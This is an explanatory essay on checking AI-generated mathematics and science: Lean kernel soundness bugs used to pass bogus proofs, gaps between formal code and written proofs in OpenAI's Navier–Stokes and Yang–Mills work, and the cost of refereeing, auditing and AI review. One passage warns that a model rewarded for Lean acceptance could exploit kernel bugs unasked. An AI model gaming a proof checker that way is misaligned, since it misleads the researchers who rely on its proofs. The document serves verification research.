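On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no "sorry" but exploited a bug in the kernel. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers, who say Kumar had help from AI. Three days after Kumar published it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

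A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious program can interfere with a kernel running in the same process. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, processes the files in a sandbox, exports the finished proof and has the kernel check the exported copy. It can also pass the proof to nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, these precautions were enough to protect against a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

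They did not stop the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", which worked even with Comparator, as Lean's release notes of 28 July (2026) acknowledge. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to Lean's release notes of 21 August (2026), the developers fixed a kernel bug the following month that had let through a bogus proof, which nanoda also accepted. They believed that another checker, lean4lean, did not have that bug. This is slightly surprising, since Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as a direct descendant of the official kernel that probably shares some of its bugs. Running several checkers reduces the risk, but it is hard to predict which of them will fail together.

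AI models are already good at finding these bugs. The August notes credit Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models, with reporting a flaw in how the kernel remembered earlier comparisons. Whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on which other pairs it had compared first. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits, both of which nanoda catches. The people in these cases were looking for bugs and reported them, but a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could find a bug without being asked to look for one.

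Errors can also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as a checked proof of the theorem, whereas Anthropic's formal proof runs to 13 million lines. The bug was in a Lean function that cuts up text, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

Readers can deal with most of these problems by rerunning old proofs with corrected kernels and other checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena now uses OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations as a test case. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* records that one independent checker stopped after seven minutes without accepting or rejecting the proof. The official kernel accepts it, and so does tenet, a checker written in C# that passed every test in Lean Kernel Arena's November table.

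### Two kinds of fidelity

If the kernel is sound, the formal theorem is true, but that alone does not show that the manuscript is right. Eigner and colleagues call a formal version statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim about the same objects, under the same conditions and with the same conclusion. They call it argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A statement-faithful version is enough to show that the author's theorem is true, but showing that the written proof is right also requires argument-faithfulness.

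*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates the difference with the theorem that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The paper's deliberately wrong proof factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and relies on the claim that neither factor is negative. But at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while this product equals −1. The correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), proves the theorem because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is not negative in the given range.

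GPT-6 Astra was given a proof that contained a false factorisation and asked to write the argument in Lean. The model worked out the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. The formal statement matched the theorem, so a reader could rely on the theorem. But a reader who took Lean's acceptance as approval of the written proof would have believed the false factorisation.

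Lean may also check a different argument from the one in a correct written proof. One such proof showed that the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix's square never add up to a negative number. A symmetric matrix is one whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal. For the matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *d*), the sum is *a*² + 2*b*² + *d*². The written proof first changed coordinates to make every entry off the diagonal zero, while GPT-6 Astra's Lean version skipped this step and added up the squares directly. Both arguments are correct, but Lean checked only the direct one.

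Bastounis and colleagues attribute such changes to revising a translation until it compiles. If the original argument is wrong, an AI system can get the translation to compile only by finding a different argument.

Errors in the formal statement are more serious, since they leave even the truth of the claim unchecked. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks on meaning. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Lean users soon found serious faults in the code, even though it had passed Lean's checks. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that the successes in an algebraic geometry book were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

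### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether smooth three-dimensional solutions can break down. Its official description lists four alternatives, A to D, and proving any one of them would solve the problem. A and B state that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D state that, for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. A and C concern fluids that fill all of space, and B and D concern motion that repeats at regular intervals in every direction.

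On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays bounded. Because C and D allow an outside force, the result does not settle whether a fluid can break down without one. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

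A group of about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the search cost $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

OpenAI gave outsiders a 166-page paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and a Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*. The repository's introduction describes its two formal theorems about Navier–Stokes as alternatives C and D. The repository includes instructions for checking the proofs with Comparator and uses a version of Lean that includes the fix for the fault Trail of Bits found. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that the community seemed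 to agree that the result was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and described two places where they differ. The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions that repeat in two directions. An operator *N* gives a function's rate of change in one fixed direction, and *N*<sup>−1</sup> undoes this operation. The lemma limits how large *N*<sup>−1</sup>*F* can be, given the size of *F*:

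- Paper: ‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>
- Lean: ‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *K*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+5</sub>

Here ‖*F*‖<sub>*r*</sub> is the largest size reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, and *C*<sub>*m*</sub> and *K*<sub>*m*</sub> are constants that don't depend on *F*. For example, the paper's bound on the second derivatives of *N*<sup>−1</sup>*F* uses derivatives of *F* up to the sixth order, while the bound in the Lean code uses them up to the seventh.

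The extra derivative comes from how the two proofs bound a sum over frequencies. Both split *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* given by a pair of whole numbers. Undoing *N* means dividing each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/(1 + |*k*|), and making up for this takes one derivative. Both proofs then sum a bound over all frequencies. The paper uses the sum of 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, which is finite in two dimensions and takes three more derivatives, for a total of four. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs five.

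The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about *F* to reach the same kind of conclusion. This need not affect the main theorem, since the functions are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof reaches its final result with the weaker bound. But a mathematician who cites the paper's four-derivative bound cannot cite the Lean code as proof of it.

The second difference is in an estimate that the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. Let *w* be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. To deal with infinite space, the proof uses a function χ<sub>*R*</sub> that equals 1 up to a distance *R* from the centre and then fades to 0. The estimate limits the pressure-flux term, which is the integral of π*w* · ∇χ<sub>*R*</sub>:

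- Paper: at most (*C*/*R*)[(*B* + 1)*B*<sup>1/2</sup> + *R*<sup>−3/4</sup>*B*<sup>3/4</sup>]
- Lean: at most *C*[(*B*<sup>1/2</sup> + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*<sup>−7/4</sup>*B*<sup>3/4</sup>]

In these formulas *B* measures the size of *w* near the centre, *A* measures how quickly *w* varies there, and *C* is a constant that may differ between the two bounds. The last terms have the same form, but the Lean bound also depends on *A*. The paper's argument relies on a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operator, but this requires an additional derivative of *w*, which introduces *A*. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare, and one cannot simply replace the other.

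Finding differences like these may take people little work. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. But to confirm its answers, they had to read both the paper and the code closely, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming". They expect to find more mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and in its related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

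Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The repository's introduction says it contains formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every lemma. The paper's 166 pages still need a referee, because the Lean check doesn't cover them.

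### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with a textbook that defines a number without showing that it exists. For a polynomial *p*, the textbook defines *n*\* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n*\* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

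The equation holds for every number *r*, but *r* has to exist. It does for the polynomial *n* − 2*x*, which has the solution *x* = 0 when *n* = 0 but no solution when *n* = 1, so *n*\* = 1 and *r* = 1/2. The polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*, so *n*\* and *r* don't exist, and the author's statement doesn't refer to any number.

Lean can hide this problem. Its usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets *n*\* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the equation, which becomes 4 = 4. A faithful translator would have noticed that *r* does not exist and declined to translate the statement.

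The theorem is that no program can always tell whether *n*\* exists when the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides *n*. Mathematicians already knew how to turn any computer program into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. The question of whether *n*\* exists can therefore amount to whether a program runs forever on at least one input. No program can answer this in general, even with a hypothetical device that could tell whether any program halts on any single input. If the device reported that the program halts on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, some later input could still make it run forever. Bastounis and colleagues build a hierarchy of harder versions of the question in the same way and conclude that faithful translation is harder than any problem at a fixed level of the hierarchy.

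This worst-case result applies to a translator that must, for every possible text, either produce a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. It doesn't establish how often translators fail on the texts that mathematicians write. The halting problem is also undecidable, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt. The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "undecided", although such a translator will leave some texts untranslated.

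A careful author would also prove that *n*\* exists before using it, so the translator would only need to translate that proof. Without that proof, readers can refuse the result, as they can refuse a program that may not halt.

The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in OpenAI's code, such as a 4 that became a 5, because noticing them doesn't require solving the halting problem. Those examples and the Meta project are better evidence about current practice. But Bastounis and colleagues chose them because they contain errors, so they don't show what share of translations fail. Measuring that share would require experts to compare a random sample of formal statements with the original claims.

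Eigner and colleagues suggest a test that readers can run, which is to change one condition or constant in the formal version and check it again. If Lean still accepts the proof without a condition that the manuscript describes as essential, the formal version probably doesn't use that condition as the manuscript does. The test can reveal an unfaithful translation but can't prove that a translation is faithful.

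### A short index of formal statements

A reader who only wants to know whether a result is true can read much less than the full manuscript. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems such as how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and whether every group is "sofic", meaning that finite permutations can approximate it. An internal version of Astra found the arguments. OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000 at its public prices, and Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, takes this to be the cost per problem. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

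The manuscripts fill 249 pages, and the repository reports no uses of "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an index in the release that lists twelve main results, with each formal theorem's name, file and axioms. Readers who want to check the translation can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

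They also have to read the definitions that these statements depend on. If the Lean definition of "sofic" were too strict, for example, some ordinary group might fail it, and a theorem that some group is not sofic would be easy to prove and of no interest. Definitions that the model wrote for the proof need the closest reading. Those from Mathlib are less of a concern because many people have used them in other proofs.

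The index lists the formal statements as "agent-reviewed", so AI systems have done the comparison with the manuscripts so far. This is weak evidence, given Meta's experience with its textbooks. An expert in each field could probably do better by reading one or two statements and their definitions. This would settle whether the theorems match OpenAI's claims, but it would not check the arguments in the 249 pages. It also would not help verify results without a formal version, which include more than half of those in the October 2026 manuscripts.

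### The Yang–Mills assessment

Five physicists took on a task of this kind in autumn 2026. It concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis for physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to construct the theory rigorously and prove that it has a "mass gap", which means that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the theory exists, and it gave the five physicists the material to assess.

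They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint reports that they checked whether the Lean formalisation, which is about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They released the code but not the accompanying 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". They judged that the model had completed the first part of the problem. The proof does not address the mass gap.

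The physicists did not need to understand the written proof to do this. If the kernel accepts the code and the formal theorem correctly expresses the intended one, the intended theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument. The choice of formal theorem is therefore crucial, and the assessment drew criticism on this point.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that the theorem is not the one required for the prize. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other methods establish the properties of the resulting theory. A compactness argument constructs a sequence of approximations and shows that they stay within certain bounds. Some of them must then approach a limit, but the argument reveals little about that limit or whether there is only one. For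 example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, but its odd-numbered terms approach 0 and its even-numbered terms approach 1. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is exactly the excluded kind and does not separately establish the required properties.

Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in comments to Mint. His opinion carries weight because he helped write the problem description. But it doesn't answer Woit's objection, since a result can be a milestone without meeting the terms of the prize. Running Lean again wouldn't settle the dispute either, because both sides can accept the formal theorem and still disagree about whether it counts as a solution. Now that the code is public, other experts can check whether its main theorem matches the Clay description.

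Beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI also claimed in its announcement to have established the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and of "completions of the Standard Model" of particle physics. Woit considers the Standard Model claim false because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. He also describes the physicists' assessments of these two additional claims as highly incomplete. Their approval of the Yang–Mills theorem therefore shouldn't be taken to cover the whole announcement.

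The physicists released the written proof about a month after the announcement, following criticism of their decision to keep it private. By then other groups had used AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof from the published code, the first within hours of the code's release. Outsiders could get a readable account without the developer's cooperation. But turning Lean code into prose is also a translation, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, and someone has to check that the prose matches the code.

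## Proofs written in ordinary language and the cost of reading them

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and they leave out steps they expect other experts to fill in. A referee fills in those steps, looks up the theorems the proof cites and checks that their conditions hold. Refereeing doesn't require access to the model, and it can catch errors that a proof assistant misses, such as a theorem statement that doesn't match what its author meant. But it takes a specialist's time, and specialists make mistakes.

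*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out a lot of bad work before anybody had to read it. AI models have reduced the effort of writing far more than the effort of checking. For a long proof in ordinary language, *R* can therefore fall below 1.

### One proof with many readers

Expert reading worked well for a result that OpenAI announced in May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Nine points in a 3×3 grid have 12 such pairs, and a large square grid of *n* points has about 2*n*. A rescaled grid has slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the maximum is *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

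An internal model disproved the conjecture, according to OpenAI (2026). For infinitely many values of *n*, its proof gives arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that 0.014 works. The improvement is tiny for any number of points one could draw, since *n*<sup>0.014</sup> is only about 25 even with 10<sup>100</sup> points.

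The result is a construction, but the claim is about a growth rate, so nobody can confirm it by measuring distances in a single arrangement, as one can with 593 spheres. Somebody had to read the argument, which replaces the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory and has to show that suitable ones exist.

A group of outside mathematicians did so and wrote a companion paper explaining the proof. Sawin's value for δ is further evidence, since he probably had to work through the argument closely to get a number from it. The companion paper also covers what mathematicians learned from the result, whereas a Lean check would have settled only whether the theorem was true. In it, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand discrete geometry better.

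### The release of October 2026

OpenAI's release on 6 October was too large for anyone to give every proof this much attention. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company groups the manuscripts into 372 families, which Free Press Journal says can each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable family for about 9% of the problems.

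Each result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%, and they count 78 counterexamples. Some of these may be easy to check directly, but the unit-distance result, also a counterexample, needed a long proof.

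The 42% of main results that have a formal version amount to roughly 156 families, which leaves 216 without one. The Economist counted only 127 papers with formal proofs, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*. The two counts may cover different things, but on either one, most of the release needs human readers. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

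On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. In a made-up example, an author rewrites *x*² − 4*x* + 3 as (*x* − 2)² + 1 instead of (*x* − 2)² − 1 and concludes that the expression is never zero. A second paper then divides by it. The expression is zero at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, so both papers fail, even if every other step is correct.

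OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says the changes included repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and fixing an outdated citation. Sources disagree about who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae's later article, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. This matters because only errors that outsiders found would show that outside checking was already working.

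### The price of a reading

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, of which only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and some are badly written. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

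Finding the right paper takes effort too. Peter Woit, the critic of OpenAI's Yang–Mills claims, complains in *Slopocalypse* that he scrolled through long lists before realising that they contained only a fraction of the release. According to L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*, he also says that checking the proofs would take many experts months even if every proof were correct.

Computing time and experts' time can be compared in dollars. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for an average result cost between $100 and $1,000. If an expert needs two 40-hour weeks to check such a result, at $100 an hour, the check costs $8,000 and *R* is between about 0.01 and 0.13.

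This leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. If attempts at each of the 4,000 problems cost the same amount, every published family cost about 11 times more to find, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, and *R* is between 0.13 and 1.3. Reading a proof could therefore cost about as much as finding one, or several times more. If three experts each check the proof independently, *R* falls to a third of that.

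At 80 hours each, the 216 families without a formal version would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Hundreds of mathematicians could share the work, but they can't easily replace one another, since a specialist in fluids can do little to check a paper about number theory. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, a field can filter its literature only while the effort per paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what its members can manage.

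### How many are wrong?

Within days, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%). This isn't a good estimate of the error rate. Some of the changes were minor, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. Nobody had read the whole release, so more errors probably remained. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

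Experts can measure an error rate properly by grading every answer to a fixed set of problems. First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, was a small version of this. Eleven mathematicians assembled ten unpublished research problems so that AI models could not have seen the answers (The Sociable, *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, 2026). Anyone could try the problems, with a deadline of one week (Howlett, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 2026).

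OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and, after feedback from experts, believed that at least five of its proofs were right. The contributors had already solved the problems, which should have made grading easier than it is for an open problem. Even so, OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

Ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With five successes, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 19% to 81%. The result also doesn't apply to the October manuscripts, because they came from a newer model and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, whereas the First Proof figure covers every problem in the set.

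Screening can greatly improve the quality of a release, but it has to be very strict when most attempts fail. Suppose the model claimed a proof for all 4,000 problems, and only 335 of the proofs were right. If OpenAI's screening passed every right proof and just 1% of the 3,665 wrong ones, the release would contain 372 proofs, of which about 37, or 10%, were wrong. The real numbers may be much better, since a model can also admit that it has failed. But outsiders can't work them out from the published successes alone, which is one reason Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

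A grader also has to check whether a correct proof is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers. Bloom's website had listed the problems as "open", meaning that he personally didn't know of a solution. Checking the arguments line by line would not have revealed that the solutions were already in the literature.

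### Auditing a sample

When there is too much to read, experts can read a random sample. Suppose they draw 60 manuscripts from 700 and find no serious errors. If a share *p* of the whole collection is faulty, the probability of a clean sample is about (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. With *p* at 5%, this is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4.6%. At 95% confidence, the clean sample therefore rules out fault rates above about 5%, but up to about 35 of the 700 manuscripts could still be faulty. An exact calculation, which accounts for no manuscript being drawn twice, lowers this limit to 32.

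These 30-odd papers could be any of the 640 that nobody read. The audit can therefore help readers such as funders or journals decide how far to trust the collection, but it is much less useful to a mathematician who wants to build on one particular theorem and still has to check its proof.

Lowering the limit takes much more reading. To show that at most 1% of the 700 papers are faulty, experts would have to read about 220 and find no faults. At two weeks per paper, this is more than eight years of work for one person, compared with a little over two years for a sample of 60.

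The calculation also assumes that experts notice every serious error. If they catch only half, finding none in a sample of 60 papers is compatible with a fault rate of about 10%. Auditors could estimate how many errors the experts miss by inserting known errors into some of the papers and counting how many the experts report, although invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The sample has to be random. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts all came from his own field, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the release. Sampling the results without formal proofs separately would also be sensible, because Lean has already checked the proofs of the others, but not whether the formal theorems match the claims.

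Errors can also spread from one paper to another. A random sample of 60 of the original 722 manuscripts would have missed all three withdrawn ones about 77% of the time, but a reader who found any one of them could have followed the dependencies to the other two. An auditor who finds a faulty paper should therefore check which others rely on it before counting the faults.

### AI referees

Another option is to have AI models do the reading, as people already do. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. The same paper says that in recent tests AI systems caught far too few significant errors in scientific manuscripts to be a useful filter. These tests covered science broadly and may not reflect what the newest models can do with a mathematical proof, but they are a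 reason not to treat an AI's approval as equivalent to a referee's report.

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that training with verified rewards checks only a model's final answer, not the steps that lead to it. Models sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps, which is a problem for proofs because the referee has to judge the steps.

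Lee used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to referee the papers in the October release. It described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". This may be correct, but the passage Lee quotes doesn't identify a faulty step, so a reader cannot confirm it. A more useful report would identify a specific error, such as a minus sign on page 40 that should be a plus. An expert could check that in minutes without trusting the AI.

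For this reason, AI referees are more useful for finding errors than for certifying that there are none. Suppose that 10 out of 200 proofs are wrong, and that an AI referee flags 8 of these along with 10% of the 190 correct ones. Experts then check 27 proofs instead of 200 and find 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The other 173 proofs still include two wrong ones, a rate of about 1.2% instead of 5%. It is uncertain whether real AI referees perform this well on research proofs, and finding out would require testing them on proofs that experts had already checked.

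If the developer revises each proof until its own AI referee finds no more errors, any that remain will be ones this referee tends to miss, so outsiders will learn very little by running it again. A referee from another company is a better test, though models with similar training may miss the same errors.

### Papers that cost less to check

Developers could also publish results in a form that takes less effort to check. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs before the others, according to Infobae. The first batch would have been much smaller, and experts could have concentrated on whether the formal theorems matched the claims. The disadvantage is delay. Some results may be hard to formalise, and mathematicians might be able to use or correct them before a formal proof exists.

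OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, before the release. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group had asked for formal proofs wherever possible and does not regard its involvement as validating the results. OpenAI says it will improve the citations and explanations in future releases. It also keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public, so outsiders can count the corrections and see what went wrong.

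In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Jiaqi Ma proposes publishing a "blueprint" alongside each paper to spare readers from having to reconstruct its argument. The blueprint is a diagram that lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and shows which ones support or contradict which others, so that readers can check one small part at a time. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide up the work of formalising a long proof in Lean, and Ma has built a prototype for research in general.

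A blueprint of the dependencies would have helped with OpenAI's sign error, because anyone who found the faulty construction could have immediately listed every result that relied on it. It would have helped less in finding the error, since a reader would still have had to work through the calculation where the sign was wrong.

Whether a blueprint is worth making depends on how many people use it. If it takes 20 hours to prepare and saves each reader 5, four readers must use it to recover the time, and an obscure result may not attract that many. An AI model could prepare blueprints for almost nothing, even for results with few readers, but it might leave out the assumption that makes the proof fail. Ma acknowledges that a good blueprint requires expert judgement and that, outside mathematics, it can make arguments easier to inspect but cannot certify them.

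Ma also doubts that better AI models would solve the problem on their own. Even if the best models became very reliable, people could still use worse ones to produce papers that look just as convincing. AI has already made survey articles so quick to write that in October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring them to pass peer review before it would post them. A similar rule for AI-generated proofs would save readers time, but referees would still have to read the proofs.

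## Predicted protein structures compared with measurements

A mathematician can determine whether a proof is correct by reading it carefully, but checking whether a protein has the shape an AI model predicts eventually requires measuring the protein.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A predicted structure lists three coordinates for each of the protein's atoms. Biologists measure distances at this scale in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The best-known predictor is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, while AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models also predict how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and the way it is positioned there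 is called its pose.

### Confidence scores are further claims

These models also estimate their own accuracy. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances between nearby atoms would match an experimental structure. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores from 70 to 90 indicate moderate to high confidence. Because the model produces the score as well as the coordinates, the score needs to be checked separately.

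Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, carried out such a check. They laid predictions over measured structures and recorded how far each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its measured position:

| pLDDT | Median error | Share with an error over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
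| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The scores are informative on average. But in a protein with 300 amino acids that all score above 90, one would expect about 30 to be more than 2 Å off, and the scores don't show which ones.

Confidence scores seem less useful for ligands. *Pyrite* (2026), whose authors have a competing proprietary model, reports that the confidence scores of three public co-folding models barely beat chance at ranking poses. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own model, OpenDDE, on 164 complexes, each pairing an antibody with its target. The model's top-ranked prediction was acceptable in 66.4% of cases. Using the measured structure to choose the best candidate would have raised this to 80.1%, so in about 14% of cases the model produced an acceptable structure but ranked an unacceptable one first.

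### Checks that need no measurement

Some predictions are wrong on their face because no real molecule could look like that. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, present a program that tests a predicted pose for such faults. Its main checks are:

- **Identity and handedness.** The ligand must have the right atoms and bonds. Many molecules have a mirror-image form with different effects in the body, so the handedness must also be right.
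- **Bond lengths and angles.** These may fall at most 25% outside the expected range.
- **Flatness.** The atoms of an aromatic ring, such as benzene's, must lie within 0.25 Å of a common plane.
- **Clashes.** A ligand atom and a protein atom must be farther apart than 0.75 times the sum of their radii. For two carbon atoms with radii of 1.7 Å, the limit is 2.55 Å.
- **Energy.** The ligand's calculated energy may be at most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule.

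The limits are loose so that real structures pass. For example, the energy limit rejects only two of the 389 measured ligands in the two test sets.

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five deep-learning programs and two conventional ones. On the older of the two test sets, the deep-learning program DiffDock did best when a pose only had to be within 2 Å of the measured one. When poses also had to pass the checks, both conventional programs did better than DiffDock. On newer complexes, which the deep-learning programs had not trained on, the conventional programs did better by either standard.

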